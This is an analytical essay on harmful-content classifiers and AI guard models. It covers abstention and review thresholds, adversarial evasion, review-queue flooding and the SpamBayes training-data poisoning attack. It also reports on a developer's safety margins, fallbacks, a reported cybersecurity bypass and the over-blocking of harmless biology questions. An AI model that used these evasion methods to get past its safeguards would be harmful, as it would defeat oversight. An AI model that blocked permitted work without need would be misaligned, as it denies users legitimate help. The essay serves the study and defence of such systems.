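Someone selling cocaine may call it "snow" in a post, and someone greeting a friend may use a slur that their own community has reclaimed as an expression of pride or affection. A classifier that relies on individual words will let the first post through and block the second, even though only the first is harmful.

A classifier made stricter about "snow" to catch drug dealers will also flag skiers, and one made more lenient about slurs to spare people who have reclaimed them will also let through abuse. Only the coded language is an adaptation to the classifier, since people who use a reclaimed slur would talk that way even if classifiers didn't exist. Dealers choose a word because the classifier doesn't recognise it, and can choose another when it does, although their customers then have to learn the new word.

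In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 social media posts: four models built for moderation, four general-purpose language models, and Perspective API, an older toxicity classifier. A third of the posts contained a slur against Black people, a third a slur against gay people, and a third a slur against women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, and in about 59% of the posts, a majority of them considered the use of the slur reclaimed.

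The systems' agreement with the community ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance. For the slur against Black people, only one system scored above zero, at 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only two systems were more accurate than that, both after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions.

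The definitions improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma's F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language didn't violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain therefore came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds, as if the researchers had raised the threshold.

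The audit may make the systems look worse than they are. The community members had to assume that each post's writer belonged to their community, which the text alone often doesn't reveal. If a friend and a bully could post the same words, the classes overlap. Most of the systems also date from 2024, and WildGuard was built to screen conversations with AI models. Still, flagging every reclaimed use is more than caution about unclear cases. Many of these posts would be clear to a well-informed reader from the community, so the errors on them fall outside the ambiguous region.

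### Missed posts on Bluesky

Bluesky publishes the labels that its moderators and software attach to posts, so outsiders can check them. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues collected four sets of 1,000 posts. Two of the researchers labelled every post according to Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share they judged harmful |
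|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine kinds of harm | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | The unlabelled posts most similar in content to the moderated set | 34.6% |
| Safe | From verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% |

In a study of Bluesky, an unlabelled post that resembled a moderated one was about 13 times as likely to be harmful as a random post. Harmful posts that Bluesky's moderation missed were therefore much more common among posts similar to those it caught. But the study doesn't show that most of the missed posts were in this group, because posts that resemble moderated ones are a tiny share of all posts on the platform.

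A post can also resemble moderated posts without being ambiguous. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 3.5 the full policy, it caught 87% of the harmful near-moderated posts, and 80% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Since Gemini could recognise most of the harmful posts, Bluesky probably missed many of them because of the limits of its own system.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found 27 harmful posts in a random sample of 1,000, of which Bluesky had labelled 6. (Majumdar and colleagues give a lower catch rate, 12% instead of 22%, but with so few harmful posts the difference is about three posts.) Of the 21 misses, 17 involved kinds of harm that Bluesky leaves to human moderators, such as rudeness and threats. Moderators mostly see posts that someone has reported, so they may never have reviewed these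 17, and a post missed because no one reviewed it is not evidence about a classifier's threshold.

Bluesky detects harmful images by applying fixed rules to a commercial classifier's scores. Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled image posts and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. They ran the unlabelled posts through a copy of the system, which flagged 47, and judged 36 of the other 289 to be harmful. In 22 of these 36, a relevant score fell between 0.55 and the threshold. The researchers call these near misses, but some thresholds were as high as 0.98, so some of the gaps were large. In the other 14, the classifier gave a high score to a category that Bluesky's rules ignored. Some images, for instance, got almost the maximum score for cleavage.

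The audit also found that false positives varied with the kind of harm. The researchers agreed with Bluesky about all 111 posts labelled as porn, but only 51% of those labelled as rude. Nearly all the "rude" posts were replies, which the researchers judged without seeing the rest of the conversation. Bluesky's moderators may have had that context, so some of the apparent errors could have been correct.

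### How much of the pattern needs an adversary

Much of the clustering near policy lines would exist without adversaries. Comedians would still seek attention, communities would use reclaimed slurs, and moderators would disagree about rudeness. Platforms learn of false positives mostly from people who thought their posts were allowed and complained.

Adversaries are most visible in spam, which made up 46% of the posts that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta restored only about 1% of that spam after complaints, which may mean that most of it was easy to recognise or that spammers seldom complain. Either way, spam is the largest group of hostile posts but provides few known borderline cases.

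Successful evasion hardly appears in these figures, because someone whose harmful post stays up has no reason to appeal. Majumdar and colleagues chose near-moderated posts for their content and didn't test whether anyone had altered them to avoid a label. The data therefore can't show what share of missed posts escaped because someone had altered them.

In 2025, Meta stopped searching for milder violations, a change that could have helped show whether people adapt to enforcement. If posts had then moved closer to severe violations, that would have been evidence of adaptation, although comedians looking for attention might have posted such material too. To distinguish them from people adapting to enforcement, Meta would need to compare accounts that had tried to evade enforcement before with accounts that hadn't. Its public reports give the overall frequency of violations, which can also rise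 because Meta removes fewer harmful posts or because reviewers label the samples differently.

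## Sending uncertain cases to review

Besides allowing or blocking an input, a classifier can abstain and pass the case to another judge, such as a human reviewer or a slower, more accurate classifier. If errors gather near a threshold, sending those cases to review may help, but reviews cost money, reviewers make mistakes, and adversaries can work out which cases a reviewer will see.

### When a review is worth its cost

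The standard rule for abstention comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a false negative has a loss of 100, a false positive 10 and a review 1, and that the reviewer is always right. If an input has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected loss is 100*p* for allowing it, 10(1 − *p*) for blocking it and 1 for sending it to review.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
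|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 9.98 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

Allowing is cheaper than a review when 100*p* is less than 1, so when *p* is below 0.01. Blocking is cheaper than a review when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 1, so when *p* is above 0.9. In general, review is the best choice when

$$\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a false negative}} \;\leq\; p \;\leq\; 1-\frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a false positive}}$$

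Without reviewers, the operator should block any input above 10/110, or about 0.09. Reviewers therefore take some inputs that the operator would otherwise allow and many that it would otherwise block.

If a false negative costs 10,000 instead of 100, the lower edge of the review range falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the upper edge stays at 0.9. Reviewers should then see even requests that are 99.9% likely to be innocent, which few people would call ambiguous. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 harmful ones, the average probability of harm is also 0.0001, so the operator should review any request that looks even slightly worse than average, unless it is bad enough to block.

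Each extra review prevents fewer errors than the last. If both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewing ten cases with a 50% chance of error prevents five errors on average, while reviewing ten with a 10% chance prevents one. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) derives this pattern from a relation that Chow found between errors and abstentions. The relation also lets an operator estimate errors without labelling any cases. If widening the review range adds 1,000 cases with error probabilities between 8% and 10%, reviewing them should prevent about 90 errors.

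That estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. The decision itself tolerates more error because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the classifier only needs to know which side of each edge of the review range an input falls on. In the example, mistaking a probability of 0.3 for 0.6 changes nothing, but mistaking 0.02 for 0.005 lets an input through without review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and recommends separate thresholds for each class. Guard models are often poorly calibrated, so an operator would do better to test several review ranges on labelled cases than to calculate one from the costs alone.

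### Reviewers who make mistakes

Suppose the reviewer gets 5% of harmful inputs and 5% of benign ones wrong. With the original costs, a review now costs

$$1 + 0.05\,\big[100p + 10(1-p)\big]$$

The range in which review is the best choice shrinks, especially when false negatives are very costly.

| Cost of a false negative | Review range if the reviewer is always right | Review range if the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time |
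|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.9 | 0.016 to 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.9 | 0.00016 to 0.017 |

Suppose a false negative carries a loss of 10,000 and an input has a 10% chance of being harmful. Blocking the input has an expected loss of 9. Sending it to review has an expected loss of about 51, almost all of it because the reviewer lets through one in twenty harmful inputs. With these losses, the operator should block any input with more than a 1.7% chance of being harmful, without sending it to review.

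Reviewers may also do worse than they would on typical cases, because the classifier sends them the hard ones. The loan reviewers in the study of forged documents missed the contradiction in 87 of 101 files that contained one. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents for business use, therefore measures the combined reliability of agents and human reviewers. To apply this to a filter, an operator would measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases the filter sends them.

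### Too many cases for the reviewers

Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). If each reviewer could judge 10,000 posts a month, they would cover 0.25% of the total.

When reviewers can't take every case in the review range, the most valuable cases to review are those close to the threshold that the operator would use without reviewers. In the first example, reviewing an input with a 9% chance of harm, which is close to that threshold, avoids an expected loss of about 9. Reviewing an input with a 50% chance avoids an expected loss of only 5, even though that input looks more uncertain, and reviewing one with a 2% chance avoids an expected loss of 2.

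Lykouris and Weng describe a common practice in which a platform removes posts above one fixed threshold, keeps posts below another and sends the rest to reviewers. They object that this ignores the length of the queue. When many posts are waiting, each new one delays the others, and harmful posts stay up in the meantime. This delay effectively raises the price of a review. If the price rises from 1 to 4 in the example above, the review range narrows from 0.01–0.9 to 0.04–0.6. Above about 9.1, no case is worth reviewing.

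Their second objection is that two kinds of post can have the same average harm but differ in how much review helps. Suppose every post of one kind is slightly beneficial, with a harm of −1. Posts of a second kind also average −1, but half have a harm of 9 and half a harm of −11. Without reviewers, the platform should keep both kinds. Reviewing posts of the first kind never changes that decision, while reviewing posts of the second removes a harmful post half the time.

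Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review only if the loss that a review would prevent outweighs the delay it would cause. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion. They also reserve one place in the queue for posts that the classifier has too little data to judge. Otherwise, the classifier might never learn about those posts, because it gets labels only for the ones it sends to reviewers. Their model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it probably overstates the benefit of review.

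### How adversaries respond to a review queue

In the earlier example of a filter that scores inputs from 0 to 100, adversaries could lower a score by up to 20 points. Suppose the operator now allows inputs that score below 40, blocks those that score 60 or more, and sends the rest to reviewers who are always right. Adversaries move the 200 harmful inputs that started between 40 and 60 to just under 40, where no reviewer sees them. The review queue then contains only the 300 benign inputs between 40 and 60. Compared with blocking everything that scores 40 or more, review prevents 300 false positives but no false negatives.

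The review queue still deters adversaries, just as mistaken blocks near a threshold can. If the operator closed the queue and allowed everything scoring below 60, false negatives would rise from 200 to 400.

Adversaries whose inputs start above 60 would spend more effort reaching 40 than success is worth, but they can still gain by getting into the review queue. Moving an input from 65 to just under 60 takes about 5 units of effort, and success is worth 20, so the attempt is worthwhile if the reviewer would pass the input more than a quarter of the time. To succeed, the adversary needs an input that people also misjudge, such as a fake invoice that looks like a supplier's usual one. Review therefore gives some adversaries a new reason to choose ambiguous inputs, and the errors that remain after review are more likely to involve such inputs.

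An adversary can also flood the queue. Suppose reviewers can judge 1,000 cases a day and normally receive 800. If someone sends 4,000 harmless but suspicious inputs, the reviewers can judge only about a fifth of the 4,800 cases that arrive. The operator must either allow the rest without review, which lets harmful inputs through, or block them, which punishes honest senders.

Systems that automatically choose between judges have the same weakness. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that altered images can lower a cheap model's confidence in its answers, so that it sends far more work to an expensive one. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) notes that an attacker could also steer cases to a less suitable judge, or to a business partner who earns a fee for each case.

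### SpamBayes and the "unsure" folder

The spam filter SpamBayes gave each message one of three labels: spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) or unsure. Some email programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, and others left them in the inbox. The recipient reviewed these messages and could easily settle doubts about gray mail. But reading unsure mail takes time, and in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues observed that too much of it is almost as troublesome as too many ordinary errors, and that a filter that labels everything unsure saves the user no time.

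They then showed how an attacker could make the filter useless. Like Stern, Mason and Shepherd in 2004, they added ordinary words to the training spam, but they added tens of thousands to each message. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. A user might then switch the filter off and receive all the spam.

The 1% figure understates how much material the attacker had to supply, because the attack messages were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail combined. A more selective attack needed some knowledge of the victim. An attacker who could guess 30% of the words in a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, changed the filter's classification of that email 60% of the time.

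One defence tested how each new message affected the filter's accuracy and discarded those that reduced it too much. In a small trial, it caught every message that contained a whole dictionary and wrongly discarded no ordinary spam. It failed against the selective attack, which targets one future email, because tests on past mail don't reveal that damage.

In another defence, Nelson and colleagues recalculated the filter's two thresholds after each round of training. The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam. But even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages, it labelled almost all spam as unsure, which left the user to sort it by hand.

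### How well guard models choose cases for review

Researchers compare ways of choosing cases for review using two measures, coverage and selective risk. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the classifier decides itself, and selective risk as its error rate on those inputs. Suppose a guard model makes 100 decisions, 20 of them wrong. If it sends the 40 it is least sure about to review, and 15 of those are wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 5/60, or about 8%.

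For choosing which decisions to review, the order of the confidence scores matters more than their calibration. A guard model that assigns 99% confidence to its correct decisions and 97% to its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but an operator can still send every decision below 98% to review.

In Hu's tests, some models still made many errors after the less confident half of their decisions was sent to people. Llama-3.1-8B got 33.2% of the remaining decisions wrong, compared with 46.4% of all decisions. More accurate models weren't always better at separating the cases that needed review. A reasoning version of the same Llama model was right 81.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 79.5%, but the reasoning model had a higher selective risk, which is the error rate on decisions not sent to people. Averaged over all levels of coverage, it was 0.121, compared with 0.096 for Qwen.

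*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's decision was right. It used 13 safety and security datasets and always tested a predictor on a dataset left out of its training. With the best predictor for Qwen3Guard, about 36% of the guard's decisions could stand without review if the operator accepted a 10% error rate, and 60% if the operator accepted 20%. For the other two guard models, the share at a 10% error rate was lower, as low as 23.8%.

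An operator who wanted at most 10% errors would therefore have to send almost two-thirds of Qwen3Guard's decisions to another judge. The share would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where most requests are harmless and easy. Many of the test inputs were attacks, and the guard got about a third of its decisions wrong. But the results also overstate the method's usefulness in one respect, because the researchers found the 10% point by checking the correct answers, which an operator wouldn't have for new inputs. The predictors' probabilities couldn't replace that check, because their confidence differed from their accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average.

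An unfamiliar input format can also make it harder to choose which cases to review. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on formats they hadn't trained on, such as a log of an AI agent's actions instead of a single request. Every public guard model tested had an expected calibration error above 30 points on at least one such format. Harmful inputs get through without review when a model is too confident in a wrong decision, and reviewers' time goes to cases that it classified correctly but with too little confidence.

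Pham and colleagues retrained a small version of Qwen3Guard on 1,000 cases, presenting each one in several formats and penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence. This cut its average calibration error on three unfamiliar benchmarks by 35 points. An operator could also review whatever Qwen3Guard labels "controversial", though this would miss its confident errors.

### A guarantee for inputs chosen by an adversary

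*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves that a classifier allowed to abstain can limit its errors even if an adversary chooses the inputs freely. Earlier guarantees usually covered only small changes to normal inputs.

Their method needs a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on labelled, normal examples.
2. Search for an alternative classifier of the same type that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the new batch.
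3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no alternative disagrees on more than a small share of the remaining inputs.

If the original classifier is wrong about many new inputs, the true rule is an alternative that fits the training examples and disagrees with the classifier on those inputs. The search for alternatives therefore can't stop while many errors remain. Examining inputs as a batch is essential because an adversary who finds one mistake can send the same input thousands of times. A large cluster of copies is suspicious even if each one looks normal.

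With *n* training examples and *n* new inputs, the method keeps two quantities below the same limit: the share of new inputs that it classifies wrongly, and the share of normal, unaltered inputs on which it abstains. The limit is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here *d* measures how flexible the type of classifier is, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With a million examples and a 1% chance of failure, the limit for a very simple type (*d* = 10) is about 2%.

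That result is weak when harmful inputs are rare. An error rate of 2% allows 20,000 mistakes in a batch of a million, so the classifier could miss all 100 harmful requests in the earlier example and still satisfy the guarantee. For a classifier as flexible as the spam filters Lowd and Meek tested, which had almost 290,000 features and were trained on 500,000 messages, the limit on the error rate is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

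The proof also assumes that the true rule belongs to the chosen type of classifier and doesn't change after training. Each input must have one correct label, which rules out class overlap. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version in which even the best classifier makes some errors, and prove that more errors and abstentions are then unavoidable. Abstention can therefore protect a classifier from unfamiliar inputs more reliably than from ambiguous ones.

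The guarantee also doesn't stop an adversary from flooding the review queue, because it limits abstentions only on normal inputs. If an adversary sends a million strange inputs, the classifier may correctly abstain on all of them, and someone still has to decide what to do with them.

### A second classifier as the reviewer

People who use a chatbot expect an answer within seconds, so uncertain cases usually go to another program rather than a person. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one that uses more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to a worker who, instead of refusing a customer's request, "escalates it to a manager".

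*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) describes a system that starts with a probe, a simple calculation on the AI model's internal activity as it writes an answer. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the request and the answer together. The final score gives the probe's judgment a weight of 55% and the language model's 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

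In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. If the probe had refused every exchange it flagged, there would have been about 110 times as many refusals. Because the second stage checks the flagged exchanges, the operator can set the probe's threshold low enough to catch most attacks without annoying many users.

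The researchers compared four designs. They paid people to look for serious vulnerabilities, meaning ways to get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
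| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the evidence that the last design is also the most secure is weaker. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find between one and two vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Any cascade also depends on its first stage, because a harmful exchange that the probe classifies as safe never reaches the second.

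A second classifier can correct the first one's misreadings, but it can't supply a fact that neither of them has. Suppose the first stage passes on 1,000 requests. It misread 700 of them, and a better classifier can sort those correctly. The other 300 have identical wording, and 30 of them come from people who plan to do harm. Under the first example's assumptions, the threshold for blocking is about a 9% chance of harm. These requests have a 10% chance, so the second stage should block all 300, although 270 are innocent. A human reviewer who sees only the same words can't do better, and would add the work of 300 reviews.

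The right kind of review therefore depends on the cause of the doubt. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing the risks of AI systems, lists alternatives to answering immediately, including sending the request to a more capable model or a human reviewer, consulting another source of information, and asking the user a question. Rerouting a request to a less capable model limits the harm of a wrong decision but doesn't resolve the doubt. For the 300 identical requests, the operator would have to learn something about the senders. It could ask them why they want the answer, but the 30 who plan harm can lie, so the replies help only if the operator can check them.

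## Blocking ambiguous requests to AI models

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could ask an AI model the same question about a virus. A developer that can't tell them apart has to treat them alike. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations and Fable 5 to the public. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that stop it from answering many questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

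### Four groups of requests

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts biology requests into four groups. The classifier allows the clearly benign group and blocks the other three.

| Group | Example | Why the classifier allows or blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | A patient asks what a routine lab result means | The answer carries almost no risk |
| Safety margin | A pupil asks about natural selection (at launch) | The request is probably benign, but blocking it makes a miss less likely |
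| Dual-use | A virologist asks for help with an experiment | The answer could help to make a treatment or a weapon |
| Clearly harmful | Someone asks how to make a biological weapon | The purpose is plain |

Dual-use requests are common in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Such requests are an example of class overlap, and Anthropic blocks all of them as a matter of policy.

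The safety margin exists because a classifier's scores are imprecise. A harmful request may score a little too low, but a developer can still catch it by also blocking requests that score just below the harmful ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A more accurate classifier would let it shrink the margin without missing more harmful requests, but the dual-use group will shrink only if Anthropic changes its policy or learns more about who is asking.

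Anthropic groups cybersecurity activity slightly differently, into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Anthropic explains that the safety margin includes some low-risk dual-use requests as well as benign ones, so not every request blocked in the margin is a false positive.

### What a fallback costs

When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app falls back to a less capable model and tells the user. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that an answer from this model is much better for the user than a refusal.

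A fallback reduces the cost of a false positive to the difference between the two models' answers. It also reduces the benefit of a correct block, because a harmful sender gets the weaker model's answer too, unless that model's own safeguards stop it. If *p* is the probability that a request is harmful, a fallback is worthwhile when

$$p\,(H_{\text{Fable}}-H_{\text{Opus}})\;\geq\;(1-p)\,(V_{\text{Fable}}-V_{\text{Opus}})$$

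Here *H* is the harm that each model's answer would do in the wrong hands, and *V* is its value to an honest user.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that an honest user values Fable's answer at $10 and Opus's at $9. A refusal costs the honest user $10, so it is justified only if Fable's answer to a harmful request would do at least about $1 million of harm. A fallback to Opus costs $1, so it is justified if Fable's answer would do at least about $100,000 more harm than Opus's. A developer that uses fallbacks can therefore justify a much wider safety margin. But a biologist with a problem that only Fable can solve loses almost as much from a fallback as from a refusal.

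The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 depends on the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, reproduced 83.8% of known software vulnerabilities from a description, and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. In writing a working exploit for part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Falling back to Opus 4.8 therefore withholds little capability from users who ask to reproduce a known flaw, but a great deal from those who ask to exploit one, whether they are attackers or defenders.

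Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 get an outright block by default instead of a fallback, although they can turn fallbacks on. In a long automated task, one block can stop hours of work, which may do more harm than leaving a single question unanswered.

A fallback notice also gives adversaries feedback, so Anthropic initially hid its safeguards on using Fable 5 to develop rival AI models. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised these safeguards to trigger a fallback.

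### Bypasses that reach only the margin

The safety margin also limits what an adversary gains by getting past the classifier. In the earlier example of a filter that scores inputs from 0 to 100, adversaries could lower a score by up to 20 points. Suppose only requests that score 70 or more before being disguised are dangerous. With a threshold of 70, disguised requests that started between 70 and 90 would get through. With a threshold of 50, the same disguises would work only for requests that started between 50 and 70, none of which is dangerous. However, the lower threshold would also block honest requests that score between 50 and 70.

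Anthropic uses this reasoning to rank jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor.

The argument assumes that a disguise can lower a score by only a limited amount. If an odd format makes a guard model give a plainly dangerous request a very low score, the request gets through despite the margin. Tests before the launch found no technique that did this for a whole class of tasks. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

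If requests in the margin are low-risk because the answers contain nothing dangerous, it doesn't matter who gets those answers. But if the requests are low-risk only because few of the people who ask mean harm, the average risk is misleading, since people who work to get past a classifier are not typical users.

The best-known bypass fits the first description. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and two rival models, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. This supports the claim that the bypass did little harm. It also means that blocking those particular requests does little to protect anyone, except as a buffer against more dangerous requests.

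### From the launch to Fable 5.2

Anthropic changed the boundary several times in the five months after the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology requests blocked | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases, but more benign coding flagged |
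| 7 August | Anthropic retrains the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 replaces Fable 5.1 | About 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 |

The Hacker News (2026) notes that the launch figure of under 5% counts every fallback, including correct ones, so the false positive rate must be lower. The overall rate also doesn't show which users are affected most. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and every one triggered a fallback, the overall rate would be only 3%, but biologists would hardly be able to use the model.

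A small outside test near the launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, suggests that the burden was indeed concentrated. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark to the model through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions included all 15 on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, 9 of 15 on college chemistry and 8 of 15 on college medicine. None of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security triggered a block. (With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between school biology and virology about one time in ten.)

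Some false positives were far from ambiguous, such as a blocked question about natural selection among giraffes. But these were not necessarily classification errors, because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards, some sessions stopped mid-task, and the excessive blocking became a running joke. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. These accounts show that users were annoyed, but not how many scientists lost useful work.

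The government was worried about harmful requests that classifiers miss. On 12 June it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier trained to block the reported technique. The block rate of over 99% applies only to that technique, and a new one might get through more often. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more.

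For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, describing benign uses in more detail. It consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology became much less likely to trigger a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

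In July, Anthropic trained a classifier to block a technique for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new version was allowed to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. The new rule matches the difference between the models, which is small for reproducing known flaws and large for exploiting them.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% with Fable 5.2. Combined with the August reduction, this would leave biology blocks at roughly 9% of their launch level, though the two comparisons may cover different products and users. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and exploit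 generation.

### A more accurate boundary or a looser one

A classifier can block fewer requests without having improved. Suppose a model receives 1,000 benign biology requests and 100 that its developer wants to block. The invented figures below show two updates that each reduce total blocks by 85%.

| Classifier | Benign requests blocked | Other requests blocked | Total blocked | Other requests missed |
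|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 800 | 99 | 899 | 1 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 55 | 80 | 135 | 20 |
| Retrained classifier | 36 | 99 | 135 | 1 |

Users would notice almost no difference between the two updates, but the first misses twenty times as many of the requests the developer wants to stop. To tell the updates apart, a developer would run the old and new classifiers on the same set of benign requests and the same set of requests that should be blocked, then publish the block rates for both sets. The second set should include disguised requests written to get past the new classifier, since adversaries will adapt to it.

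For the August update, Anthropic reported how much fallbacks had fallen and said it had verified that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests and dual-use research. This is evidence that the classifier improved, because Anthropic retrained it instead of only raising its threshold, but the statement does not include a catch rate. If the new classifier catches everything it should, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

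Anthropic's September figure of 60% fewer false positives reflects both a better classifier and a change in policy. Anthropic attributed part of the reduction to its decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities, which had previously been blocked on purpose. Allowing these requests reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate.

The meaning of "false positive" also varies between documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines it as a use the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a benign request deliberately blocked in the safety margin might not count, but the August announcement counts such requests. The system card reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Under its definition, both can be true even if the margin catches more benign requests.

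Some published tests cover half of the comparison. In ExploitBench, a model tries to exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Later versions could be tested the same way, though the test doesn't measure how well the safeguards recognise disguised requests. Anyone could measure the other half by repeating the test with 120 academic questions. The Fable 5.1 system card has sections on coverage of cyber harms and on defensive coding, which are the right two measurements for comparing successive versions.

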